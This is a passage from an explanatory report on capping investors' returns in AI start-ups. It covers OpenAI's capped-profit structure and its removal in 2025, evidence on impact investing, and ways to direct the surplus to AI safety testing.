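With a $50 million cap, Romeo receives $45 million if the feature goes badly and only $50 million if it goes well. He shares the losses but not the gains, so he opposes a feature that is profitable and good for society. He loses money at any cap between $45 million and $55 million. A $500 million cap is too high to affect him. With a $5 million cap, his payout is the same whatever happens, so even a slight concern for other people would persuade him to agree to the feature.

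Writing for ECGI, Weiss concludes more broadly that capped owners will be less willing to give up profit now for a larger profit later, a trade that stricter safety standards often require. The example supports this for a feature with an uncertain payoff. But much safety work makes results less uncertain, and a cap near the expected payout makes owners more willing to fund that kind of work.

Suppose that if Alpha releases its product untested, it has an even chance of selling for $120 million or, after a scandal, for $70 million. Testing would prevent the scandal but take enough time and money that Alpha would certainly sell for $94 million. Juliette would receive an average of $47.5 million without the tests and $47 million with them, so she votes against testing. Romeo would average only $42.5 million without the tests, because his share of the $120 million sale would be capped at $50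 million. He would receive $47 million with them, so he votes in favour. The cap makes him less willing to gamble, and whether that helps society depends on whether doing the safety work is a bigger gamble than skipping it.

Setting the cap well above what the investor can reasonably expect could avoid Weiss's problem. The cap would lose most of its effect on behaviour but would still collect a surplus from an extraordinary success. Letting Romeo keep part of the gain above his cap would also work, though he would have to keep at least half of it for the feature not to cost him money. It may be simplest to deny capped investors a veto over safety features, since Romeo's reluctance matters in the example only because he can block the decision.

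### Ways around a cap

A cap limits only the returns it counts, and large technology companies often invest in AI start-ups for other benefits, such as early access to their products, the chance to recruit their engineers or sales of computing power to them. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture arms in which only 11% put financial aims ahead of strategic ones. In 2023, deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups worldwide, but that figure includes what ordinary funds contributed to those deals, and a few enormous investments dominate such totals. A twelve-person company is much more likely to deal with a fund that only wants a profit.

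Suppose a cloud computing company invests $2 million in a start-up, with returns capped at three times the investment. Its profit on the shares can be at most $4 million. If it also sells the start-up $5 million of computing a year at a 40% margin, it makes $10 million from those sales over five years. Because the cap doesn't apply to sales, the company still has a strong financial reason to encourage the start-up to train larger models, whatever the risks.

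Even fair deals can cause this problem because, as Weiss points out, an investor who charges the market price or less still comes to depend less on its capped shares. Individuals can profit in the same way. Weiss cites press reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing business, with companies in which Sam Altman had a stake, including the fusion company Helion and the online forum Reddit.

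Instead of buying a start-up, a large company can also hire its staff and license its technology, with the licence fee repaying the investors. In 2024 Amazon made such a deal with Adept, Google with Character.AI and Microsoft with Inflection. If a company spent $1 billion this way, paying the staff $700 million and the start-up a $300 million licence fee, an investor with 10% would receive $30 million. That is below the $40 million cap in the first example, so there would be no surplus, compared with $60 million from an ordinary sale.

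Financial investors have tricks available too, unless the contract prevents them:

- An investor sells its shares to a new owner for $40 million just before the company is sold. If the new owner's cap is 20 times what it paid, the limit jumps from $40 million to $800 million. The cap has to stay with the share and keep the original price as its base.
- An investor facing a $40 million limit puts in another $2 million shortly before a billion-dollar sale. If the contract adds its investments together, the limit rises to $80 million, and the extra $2 million brings in about $40 million. Each investment needs its own cap.
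- The company moves its best product into a new company with the same owners and no cap. The cap should cover anything that receives the start-up's technology or staff.

Rules like these can deal with share sales much more easily than with strategic benefits, because nobody can reliably price seeing a new model six months before competitors do. The contract can require someone without shares to approve any purchase from an investor, but a fair price doesn't remove the investor's motive to sell more. Choosing investors who have no other business with the company is better protection. Weiss accepts that a cap can work when investors mainly want financial returns, have no commercial ties to the start-up and face a limit low enough to matter. The clinic company could probably meet all three conditions if it raised money from an ordinary fund willing to accept a cap.

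### The price in capital and talent

Most ordinary funds would not accept a cap on their returns. Weiss argues that a venture fund looks for companies that could each repay the entire fund, and a capped investment is less likely to do so. Investors also look at dozens of companies for each one they back, so an unfamiliar structure gives them an easy reason to move on. This argument is based on incentives, not on data about what capped companies have had to give up, but simple arithmetic suggests the sacrifice could be severe.

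Suppose an investor can buy 10% of a company for $2 million and estimates that the company has a 4% chance of selling for $1 billion, a 16% chance of selling for $50 million and an 80% chance of failing. The stake is worth $4.8 million on average. Capping the investor's return at 20 times the investment, or $40 million, reduces that average to $2.4 million.

The founders could offer more shares to make up the difference, but extra shares would raise the investor's payout only if the company sold for $50 million, because the cap already limits the payout from a billion-dollar sale to $40 million. To bring the average back to $4.8 million, the founders would have to give the investor 40% of the company instead of 10%. Raising the cap would be cheaper for them. With a cap of 50 times the investment, the investor could collect the full $100 million from the billion-dollar sale, but there would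 be no surplus.

Employees make a similar calculation. Start-ups offer shares to make up for below-market salaries, so employees whose shares are capped may ask for more pay. In the earlier example, the engineer who gave up $240,000 in salary could receive at most $2.4 million. Without the cap, if the engineer held 0.5% of the company, a billion-dollar sale would pay $5 million. At a 4% chance of such a sale, the cap costs the engineer $104,000 on average, or $26,000 for each of the four years. A company with ten such engineers might have to pay another $260,000 a year in salaries, which is more than the tester and the audit cost. A small company that wants a cap would do well to exempt its employees.

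A company without Anthropic's appeal to investors can still lower the cost of a cap by setting it so high that nobody expects to reach it. Weiss suggests that such structures may work better as publicity than as a restraint. But a very high cap isn't necessarily dishonest. Investors who think they are almost certain never to reach the cap should charge very little to give up the returns above it, and whoever receives the surplus gets a claim that could be worth a great deal if the company becomes enormously powerful.

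A cap on the whole fund avoids much of the trouble with founders and employees. The limited partners agree to it when they join, and the company sells ordinary shares at an ordinary price, so founders don't have to explain anything unusual to later investors. But the company's other owners keep their full incentive to rush, so this kind of cap is mainly a way to raise money for safety. It also depends on finding limited partners who will accept lower returns.

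### Who accepts lower returns

Some investors will accept lower returns in exchange for social benefit. *Impact investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda, 2021) compared 159 impact funds, which state both a social and a financial aim, with 4,500 traditional venture and growth funds that began between 1995 and 2014. Impact funds earned 4.7 percentage points a year less, after allowing for differences in industry, region, starting year and the manager's number of earlier funds.

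The typical gap was probably smaller than the average suggests. Without those adjustments, the average traditional fund earned 11.6% a year and the average impact fund 3.7%, but the medians were 7.4% and 6.4%. The traditional average includes 22 funds from the late 1990s, when few impact funds existed, that returned more than 100% a year. Returns were available for only 76 of the 159 impact funds.

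Investors who earned low returns may have expected higher ones, so Barber and colleagues tested whether investors knowingly accepted less. They examined about 24,000 investments in funds by some 3,500 investors. They forecast each fund's return from information available when it was raising money, mainly the performance of the same manager's previous funds. They then measured how much a higher forecast and a social aim each raised the chance that an investor would choose a fund. If a social aim attracts investors as strongly as three extra percentage points of expected return, investors are willing to give up three points for it. By this measure, investors accepted expected returns 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points lower from funds with a social aim.

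The willingness varied greatly between investors:

| Type of investor | Willingness to accept a lower return |
|---|---|
| Development organisations | High |
| Banks and insurers | High, probably to satisfy regulators or win local goodwill |
| Public pension funds | High |
| Foundations | Small, and present only in some versions of the analysis |
| Investors under laws that restrict non-financial aims | Lower than others |

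The abstract of an earlier draft, also titled *Impact Investing*, reported that endowments and private pension funds were not willing to accept lower returns for a social purpose. US law limits how far a private pension fund can sacrifice its members' returns in this way, so the pension funds' trustees may have had little choice.

Investors gave up the most return for funds devoted to the environment, poverty, or businesses run by women and minorities. Funds for health, education and small businesses attracted money at about the same rate as traditional funds. Barber and colleagues treat this result as preliminary because each group was small, but they suggest that people give up more for something they regard as a public good than for something that might be profitable anyway. If so, anyone who raises money by promising that AI safety is good business may find investors less willing to give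 up returns.

The hypothetical 20-company fund earned 15.0% a year without a cap and 11.6% with a 3-times cap on the whole fund. That 3.4-point difference is within the range that investors in the study accepted. The 10-times cap on each investment reduced the return by 10.5 points, which is far outside that range. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of the fund-wide cap because it assumes that the fund is certain to find its 60-times winner. If the fund has only an even chance of finding it and otherwise loses that $5 million investment, the cap reduces the average payout from $255 million to $202.5 million. This is equivalent to the yearly return falling by 2.5 points, from 9.8% to 7.3%.

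The study's findings may not hold for a capped fund. None of its categories was AI safety, and the decisions it covers ended in 2014. More importantly, investors in impact funds accepted a lower return on average but could still keep an unexpectedly large one, which a cap would prevent. Some investors who would accept three percentage points less on average may refuse to give up the chance of an enormous gain.

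However, not all of a fund's limited partners need to accept a cap. If development organisations and foundations supplied $40 million of the invented fund's $100 million, their share of the uncapped $405 million would be $162 million. Capping only their return at 3 times their investment would give them $120 million and leave a surplus of $42 million. A private pension fund could supply some of the other $60 million and keep its full return.

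## How OpenAI's return cap was built and removed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff. In its March announcement, *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise that much and still serve its mission. The mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people, benefits everyone. OpenAI therefore set up a partnership, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investors' money with a cap on each investor's return.

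### The 2019 terms

First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. Employees had caps too, and anything the partnership earned beyond all the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds, when investors would be taking less risk.

Investors and employees also signed agreements accepting that the mission came before their financial stakes. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the partnership. Those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay investors.

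OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create far more value than it would owe investors and staff, and that it wanted most of that value to benefit everyone. It also said it had designed the partnership to put the mission ahead of investors' returns. Weiss interprets the cap as part of that design.

A 100-times cap does much more to share wealth than to soften the profit motive. TechCrunch pointed out when OpenAI announced the cap that someone who invested $10 million would reach it only after receiving $1 billion. Until then, that investor has almost the same reasons to want fast growth as any other. Elon Musk, a co-founder who later sued OpenAI, was asked in court whether capped profits were compatible with the nonprofit's purpose. He replied, "It depends on how high the cap is" (Fortune, 2026).

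### Lower caps that could rise

OpenAI kept most of the later caps private. It refused to disclose the cap on Microsoft's first investment, according to Fortune (2019). Weiss cites a press rumour that it was 20 times the investment. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, describing the cap in 2021 as "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap for new investors.

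Musk's lawsuit made some of the figures public in May 2026. The court documents gave each investor a "target redemption amount", which worked as its cap in dollars. Microsoft's was $92 billion, or roughly seven times the approximately $13 billion it invested, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). The University of Michigan's was $2 billion, or 100 times the $20 million it invested, according to *Michigan's $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot* (Ground News).

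The 2023 agreement also valued the intellectual property the nonprofit had contributed at $60.8 million and set the nonprofit's target at 100 times that, or $6.08 billion. All the targets totaled $275 billion, and the nonprofit would receive a surplus only after OpenAI had paid that much.

The 2023 terms also let Microsoft's target rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation, until OpenAI had paid it in full. In 2023, the press reported a similar rise for OpenAI's caps, but according to the forum post, OpenAI hadn't acknowledged it. At that rate, a cap doubles in less than four years. Ignoring inflation, a 100-times cap becomes 249 times after five increases and 619 times after ten. Microsoft's $92 billion target would become about $570 billion after ten increases.

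A cap that rises every year works much like interest on a debt. If a company is worth less than it owes its investors, it can produce a surplus only by growing faster than the debt. Paying investors early would stop the increases, but OpenAI was raising money for computing and could not afford to pay Microsoft $92 billion. So the nonprofit's surplus depended on OpenAI growing by more than 20% a year, possibly for a long time.

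### Whether the cap would have applied

In 2019 a cap of 100 times the investment looked unlikely to apply, because start-up investments rarely return that much. By early 2025 OpenAI's value had risen to $300 billion. In an article republished by Advisor Perspectives, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson thought this might put some of the earliest investors close to their limit.

Microsoft's cap was much lower, and by October 2025 OpenAI had grown enough for Microsoft's stake to exceed it. That month, Microsoft exchanged its old claim for shares worth about $135 billion, according to GeekWire. Its cap would have been about $110 billion after one 20% increase, before inflation. Removing the cap was therefore immediately worth up to $25 billion to Microsoft, at least on paper, plus any later growth in the shares.

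### The campaign for and against removal

OpenAI came under pressure to remove the cap as it raised new money. Its $6.6 billion funding round in late 2024 depended on OpenAI restructuring and removing the cap within two years, according to a Reuters article that Weiss cites. A later round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank required a restructuring by the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman*. Olson writes that SoftBank could cut its contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't become a for-profit company, but Altman told reporters that SoftBank was willing to pay the full amount anyway.

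In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have exchanged its control for a large block of shares. The following April, AI researchers, legal scholars and at least three Nobel laureates signed an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. They warned that the plan would remove most or all of the safeguards that OpenAI had called important to its charitable purpose.

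OpenAI revised the plan in May 2025. The nonprofit would keep control of the company, but investors would hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns. Altman said the cap had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. If competitors divide the industry's profits, no company is likely to earn so much that the public needs a special claim on its earnings.

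Investors lose nothing from a cap they never expect to reach, so wanting a 100-times cap removed suggests that they expect enormous profits. That inference is weaker for Microsoft's seven-times cap, which could cost an investor billions if the company were very successful but still had strong rivals. Microsoft could therefore agree with Altman about competition and still want the cap removed.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, promised to check that the new plan suited OpenAI's charitable purpose and left the nonprofit with appropriate control. In October she issued a "statement of no objection", according to Fortune. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told the magazine that his office wouldn't oppose the plan in court. He said he had secured concessions on safety, the use of charitable assets and keeping OpenAI in California, but he didn't mention the return cap.

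### What the nonprofit received instead

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed its recapitalisation, in which everyone with a financial claim on the company exchanged that claim for shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion. He added that the Foundation still controlled the company and would receive more shares if the company's value reached a certain milestone. The Foundation held 26% of the company and Microsoft 27%.

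The table compares the Foundation's old and new claims if the company were sold for cash. It assumes that OpenAI would have paid all the 2023 targets in proportion to their size, so the nonprofit would have received 2.2% of the first $275 billion and all of the rest. The third column assumes that every target had risen by 20% ten times. The table leaves out the extra shares, investors who arrived after 2023 and any dilution of the 26%.

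| Sale price | Old claim at 2023 caps | Old claim after ten increases | 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $26 billion |
| $500 billion | $231 billion | $11 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $981 billion | $28 billion | $325 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $3.33 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The Foundation's shares are worth far more than its old claim if the company does badly, and far less if it does extraordinarily well. At the 2023 caps, the two would be worth the same if the company sold for about $363 billion. After ten increases in the caps, that price would be about $2.25 trillion.

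The value of the Foundation's shares in October 2025 implied that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. Assuming one increase in the caps, the Foundation's old claim would have been worth $177 billion at that valuation, or $47 billion more than the shares. But that figure leaves out the investors who had promised $36.6 billion in the two later rounds. If OpenAI owed them even 1.3 times their money, the difference would disappear. So the exchange may have been roughly fair at that valuation, while giving up most of what the nonprofit would have received from the enormous success the cap was designed for.

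Comparing the claims at the same sale price is also a little unfair, because OpenAI might have raised less money if it had kept the cap. At a value of $1.25 trillion, the Foundation's 26% is worth $325 billion. With two increases in the caps, the old claim would be worth that much if the company sold for about $710 billion. The shares are therefore worth more than the old claim if the cap would have kept OpenAI's value below $710 billion. The Foundation can also sell shares now to pay for its work, whereas it would have received a surplus only after OpenAI had paid its investors.

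The Foundation's 26% stake may also have shrunk. At the trial, OpenAI's representatives valued the stake at nearly $200 billion when the company was worth $852 billion. A 26% stake would have been worth about $222 billion, so new shares had probably diluted it.

### The case for the change and the case against

OpenAI's main defence is that the nonprofit has kept its mission and its control of the company, and now has far more money. Taylor testified that the new structure could attract a wider range of investors and so made the mission less likely to fail. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, defended the size of Microsoft's possible return by pointing to the risk. When Musk's lawyer wrote down $92 billion, Nadella told him, "You should write '92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'" The risk is a fair answer to anyone who looks only at the return on the one investment that worked.

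David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, criticised the 2023 terms. Microsoft's target was 15 times the nonprofit's, and he doubted that Microsoft's contribution had been 15 times as important. Luciano-Adams reports that he also said each 20% increase for investors would come out of the nonprofit's surplus. His criticism suggests that the nonprofit had lost much of its claim before the recapitalisation. In the table, the old claim at $1.25 trillion is worth only $28 billion after ten increases, which supports this.

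Critics also doubt that the nonprofit is independent enough to use its control. Marc Toberoff, another of Musk's lawyers, pointed out that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Nadella acknowledged that after Altman's dismissal in 2023 he approved some candidates for the nonprofit's board and vetoed others. OpenAI can't easily dismiss the overlap between the boards, even though the lawyer who raised it was trying to win a case for Musk, who owns a competing AI company.

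The evidence that the cap made OpenAI more careful is weaker. Olson argued that investors with unlimited returns would push it to release products faster, but Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen thought OpenAI had been rushing risky products to market since 2023, when the cap was still in place. The cap also didn't cover Microsoft's strategic benefits. The 2023 agreement gave Microsoft exclusive rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology, and in 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's computing services. Removing the cap therefore probably affected who would receive the money more than how OpenAI behaved.

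### The position in December 2026

Musk's case did not settle whether OpenAI was entitled to make these changes. Musk, who had donated $38 million to OpenAI, accused its leaders of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. He argued that the breach became complete, or at least apparent to him, only when Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps. OpenAI answered that he had sued too late, since he had stopped donating in 2017 and the for-profit arm dated from 2019.

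On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took less than two hours to agree with OpenAI that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. The jury therefore made no finding on whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) quotes OpenAI's lawyer calling the decision substantive and Musk's lawyer calling it technical. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

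OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a share listing in June, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (ABC News, 2026). *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that in September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the work still needed on safety and alignment. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) now puts the listing in the first half of 2027. Even without a cap, OpenAI can't raise money on any terms it likes. It is seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after finding too little interest in a round of $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described $11 billion of new funding in November.

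The public still doesn't know most of the individual caps, including those on employees, or what the investors of 2024 and 2025 would have received if OpenAI had kept the cap. Some doubt also remains about whether every cap has gone. OpenAI says all its shareholders now own the same type of ordinary stock, which most readers took to mean that the caps had ended. But the organisers of *Not for Private Gain* wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the details of its "current profit caps", as Weiss notes. A public filing for OpenAI's listing would probably settle this, since Anthropic's filing sets out the rights of each share class.

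### What a seed-stage company can learn from it

The clinic company could face the same demand on a much smaller scale. It might cap its first investor's return and later need $10 million from a fund that wants every cap removed. With three months of cash left, the founders would probably agree. The first contract should set out what the recipient of the surplus gets if the cap is removed. OpenAI had to negotiate this with its investors and two attorneys general as funding deadlines approached. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI had said only that it might update the structure as the world changed.

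The founders should also be wary of a cap that rises. The 20-times cap in the earlier example applied once the company sold for more than $400 million. If the cap rose by 20% a year, after ten years it would apply only to a sale above $2.48 billion. A billion-dollar sale could therefore leave no surplus, even though the annual increase may sound like modest compensation for waiting.

Ordinary shares may be the better choice for a small company whose main aim is to raise money for safety. At the odds used earlier, a 4% chance of a $1 billion sale and a 16% chance of a $50 million one, the surplus above the 20-times cap would average $2.4 million. A foundation holding 5% of the company's shares would also receive $2.4 million on average, but it would receive money in one case in five instead of one in 25. It would also have the same kind of shares as everyone else, so a later investor would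 have less reason to demand a change.

OpenAI's experience is a poor guide to how easily the clinic company could persuade investors to accept a cap. Investors accepted OpenAI's unusual terms because they wanted a share of a famous laboratory, and they gained the power to demand changes because OpenAI needed tens of billions of dollars. If the clinic company found a fund willing to accept a cap, it might never need enough new money to face the same pressure.

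The clinic company would also lack the public scrutiny that OpenAI faced. The attorneys general reviewed OpenAI's plans because a charity controlled the company and stood to lose its claim. If the clinic company only promised its surplus to safety work, outsiders might never learn that the promise had changed. As with the testing covenant, the contract should require an outsider's consent to drop the promise.

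## Directing the surplus into safety capacity

Founders and investors who agree on a return cap still have to decide where the surplus goes. If the contract commits the surplus only to "AI safety", the money might be spent on conferences. They need to settle who receives it, what it may buy, who chooses the projects and who checks the accounts. They should do this while nobody knows whether the surplus will be nothing or $60 million, because agreement gets harder once the money exists.

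### Four possible recipients

Although the company's success produced the surplus, giving it the money may not increase safety spending. A surplus usually appears when somebody buys the company, and the buyer then owns its safety budget too. If the clinic company sells for $1 billion and $60 million of that goes into its safety budget, a buyer that had planned to spend $5 million a year on safety could use the surplus instead for twelve years and keep the savings. A buyer that expected this would offer a higher price, so much of the $60 million would end up with the other shareholders. Giving the surplus to the company makes more sense under a limit on dividends, when the company stays independent and the money arrives gradually.

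A pool shared by a fund's companies avoids that problem. In the earlier example, a 3-times cap on the whole fund produced a surplus of $105 million. Spending 5% of that each year would provide $5.25 million, enough to pay for almost six of the three-person safety teams described earlier. But a ten-year fund has sold most of its companies by the time it has a surplus, so the pool would have to help the companies in the general partner's next fund. The general partner could then advertise free safety help to new founders at the expense of the first fund's limited partners. Those limited partners might reasonably insist that the pool also serve companies in which the general partner has no stake.

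An independent nonprofit can test companies regardless of who owns them and publish what it finds, but it may close before the contract ends. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a pool of more than $10 million for independent research, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies have supported since 2023. The Meridian Institute ran the pool until announcing its own closure in June 2025. The Forum now manages the pool. Those four companies founded the Forum, so the developers' own association manages money partly meant for outside evaluation of their most advanced models. A surplus contract should name a second recipient in case the first closes, and exclude any organisation that the tested companies control.

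Public-interest research can help companies that have no connection to the fund. For example, $2 million might pay doctors to write and mark 10,000 patient messages in several languages, which every maker of clinic software could use in its tests. The researchers would have to keep some messages secret, or developers could train their programs on the answers. The shared messages would make testing cheaper for the clinic company, but it would still need someone to run the test and founders who cared about the result.

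| Recipient | Good use of the money | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The company's safety budget | Testing at a company that stays independent | The company or its buyer spends less of its own money |
| A pool for the fund's companies | Shared specialists and outside tests | It mostly benefits the general partner's next fund |
| An independent nonprofit | Published tests of any company | It closes, or comes under the influence of the companies it tests |
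| Public-interest research | Test data and methods that anyone can use | No young company gets direct help |

### Rules for spending the money

The contract should describe permitted spending about as precisely as the testing covenant describes the test. It could allow testers' wages, outside audits, security reviews and shared test data, and exclude marketing, product development and research that mainly makes models more capable. It could also reserve half the money for companies with fewer than fifty employees, since a nonprofit may otherwise come to favour famous developers, whose problems attract more attention.

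The general partner shouldn't choose the projects, because free testing makes its own companies more valuable. A board of five might have two people who have tested AI systems, a nurse or someone else who knows the users, an accountant and a person the limited partners choose. None of them should own shares in a company that could receive help. The general partner could attend meetings without a vote, since it will often know which start-ups are about to launch.

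Both the fund's calculation of the surplus and the spending of it need an audit. The fund's investors gain if the surplus is understated, and the fund could understate it by deducting, for example, $10 million of doubtful expenses, so the recipient should have the right to have its own accountant inspect the fund's books. For the spending, an accountant can confirm that a tester received $60,000 but can't tell whether the test was any good, so the board should pay an outside expert to repeat a few tests each year.

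Investors may want to change the rule once a large surplus looks likely. Fund agreements commonly let the general partner and a majority of the limited partners, counted by money invested, amend the terms. A charity that the agreement merely mentions may have no say. The charity would be safer as a limited partner, with a special interest in the fund that pays nothing until the other partners reach their cap and then receives all further proceeds. The agreement can then require the charity's consent to any change in that interest. The charity's board should be free to update what the money buys, because nobody knows what testing will look like in ten years, but it shouldn't be able to return the money to investors.

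### Why the money comes too late

Good rules don't help a company that needs a tester before the fund has any surplus. The timeline below follows the clinic company and the 20-company fund with a 3-times cap, assuming the fund sells its one big winner in the ninth year.

| Year | Clinic company | Fund | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signs the deal and looks for a tester | Starts investing | None |
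| 1 | Runs its first tests and launches | Keeps investing | None |
| 2 | Tests again when the model changes, and has its first audit | Keeps investing | None |
| 3–6 | Grows, or runs out of money and closes | Makes its last new investments and sells a few companies | None |
| 7–8 | May find a buyer | Sells more companies | None |
| 9 | May belong to somebody else | Sells the big winner | $105 million |
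| 10 | May belong to somebody else | Closes | None after this |

The other nineteen companies return a total of $105 million, which happens to equal the surplus. That total is far below the $300 million the limited partners may receive, so the surplus depends entirely on the winner. A fund without such a winner has no surplus, even if its rules are well drafted.

One remedy is to spend some money on safety at the start and recover it from any later surplus. Suppose the $100 million fund advances $2 million this way. If each of its 20 companies needs $150,000 of testing and auditing, the total is $3 million, so the advance can't cover all of it. It could pay one shared specialist $300,000 a year for four years and buy 13 outside tests at $60,000 each.

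The fund then invests the remaining $98 million. The next table assumes that it buys slightly smaller stakes in the same companies and that the testing doesn't change how they perform. Limited partners may receive up to three times the $98 million, and then recover the $2 million from whatever is left. The figures exclude fees and the general partner's share of profits.

| Fund's receipts without the advance | Receipts with the advance | Limited partners get | Change for limited partners | Left for safety work |
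|---|---|---|---|---|
| $105 million | $102.9 million | $102.9 million | −$2.1 million | $0 |
| $250 million | $245 million | $245 million | −$5 million | $0 |
| $405 million | $396.9 million | $296 million | −$4 million | $100.9 million |

If no surplus comes, the limited partners bear most of the loss. A general partner who takes 20% of profits would bear $420,000 of the $2.1 million loss in the first row, and nothing if the fund lost money overall. The middle row is awkward because the fund does well, returning two and a half times its investors' money, yet repays none of the advance. Even in the best case, the limited partners end up $4 million worse off, because they get back $2 million that would otherwise have grown to $6 million.

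If the contract includes the $2 million advance in the amount the cap multiplies, the limited partners can collect three times the advance and then recover the advance as well.

A foundation could provide the $2 million instead, so that the fund could invest its full $100 million. If the fund has an even chance of finding its big winner, the foundation would recover $1 million on average. The $2 million of safety work would therefore cost the foundation about $1 million, plus whatever it could have earned on the money over nine years. The general partner could also provide the advance, but $2 million is a whole year's fee. The companies shouldn't have to repay anything, because founders will ask for less testing if they know it creates a debt.

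### Organisations that already give away investment gains

No fund operating in December 2026 is publicly known to cap its investors' returns and spend the surplus on safety capacity for young AI companies. Fund agreements are usually confidential, so such a fund might exist without publicity. But *Founder Toolkit* describes at least ten venture investors with an interest in AI safety and mentions no return cap for any of them. Several organisations give away their investment gains without needing a cap, because the money already belongs to someone who wants to give it away.

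Metaplanet is the investment firm of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its profits go towards AI safety nonprofits, according to the directory. It has a single limited partner and no closing date, so it can wait for its companies to grow and doesn't have to persuade a pension fund to accept lower returns. It also invests outside AI. *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship*, a forum guide for founders, quotes Metaplanet as saying that it invests in "deep tech that benefits humanity in the long run" and also makes grants.

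Astera, a private foundation, treats grants and investments as parts of the same budget. Astera's *Strategic Investments* points out that a grant-maker never gets its money back, whereas an investor sometimes does and can use it again. If half of each year's spending eventually came back and Astera spent it in the same way, every $1 million would support $2 million of work. The directory says Astera's returns go to AI safety nonprofits, but Astera itself promises only that they will go to "philanthropic purposes". Astera has plenty of money to try this, since ProPublica's *Astera Institute* lists assets of $2.62 billion and expenses of $106 million in 2024.

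A third organisation, Macroscopic Ventures, is a nonprofit that invested in Anthropic's first two major funding rounds. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* puts its 2025 grants at around $30 million, for work on AI misuse, conflict and the welfare of AI systems. Its past grants include support for academic programmes and research institutes, which is very different from lending a tester to a twelve-person company.

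These investors have the same timing problem as a capped fund. In the forum exchange *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, someone asked an Anthropic investor whether any profits had come out yet. The investor admitted that being unable to sell shares was a big constraint, and that investing in start-ups to fund philanthropy would work badly if very powerful AI arrived soon.

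Daniel Yu, the founder of Wasoko, proposed the Snowball Fund to supporters of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The fund would have raised money from many small donors and invested $100,000 in any start-up that had raised at least $300,000 elsewhere, provided that at least one founder shared the movement's aims and the business wasn't clearly harmful. Founders would also have pledged to donate part of their own gains. The fund would have reinvested its returns and probably given nothing away for at least five years. Yu and others had committed $1 million to start it.

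The proposal capped each donor's share of the votes at about 2%. It had no cap on financial returns because donors expected none. Its rules would have kept the cost of choosing companies low, since another investor would already have examined each one. But the rules also left almost no time for a safety review, because the organisers planned to spend about 30 minutes on a call with each founder.

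The Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal, proposes that AI companies promise windfall distributions, which are donations from extreme profits. A company would owe them once its annual profits passed a set share of world economic output. If that share were 0.1%, a company would owe nothing until it earned well over $100 billion in a year, so the promise would never have paid for the clinic company's tester.

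| Model | Return cap on investors? | Where the gains go |
|---|---|---|
| Metaplanet | No, it has one limited partner | AI safety nonprofits |
| Astera | No, it invests its own money | Philanthropic purposes |
| Snowball Fund (proposed) | No, its backers are donors | More start-ups, then effective altruism organisations |
| Windfall Clause (proposed) | No, it applies to a company's profits | Broad public benefit |
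| OpenAI Foundation | Not since October 2025 | Health, AI resilience and community groups |

### What the OpenAI Foundation has spent

Only the OpenAI Foundation ever had a claim on money above a true return cap, and in the recapitalisation it exchanged that claim for ordinary shares. At the end of 2025 it held OpenAI equity worth $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reported that this made it the richest charity in the United States, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation, based on a tax filing that The New York Times had obtained.

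Its grants in 2025 came to about $41 million, or 0.025% of those holdings. Nearly all of that was a first round of $40.5 million for more than 200 nonprofits (The Hill, *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*). In March 2026, Taylor promised at least $1 billion over the next year (*Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). IT之家 reported that by December the Foundation had approved $1 billion of commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

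The larger announcements show where some of this money is going:

| Announced in 2026 | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April | $100 million | Research on Alzheimer's and other diseases |
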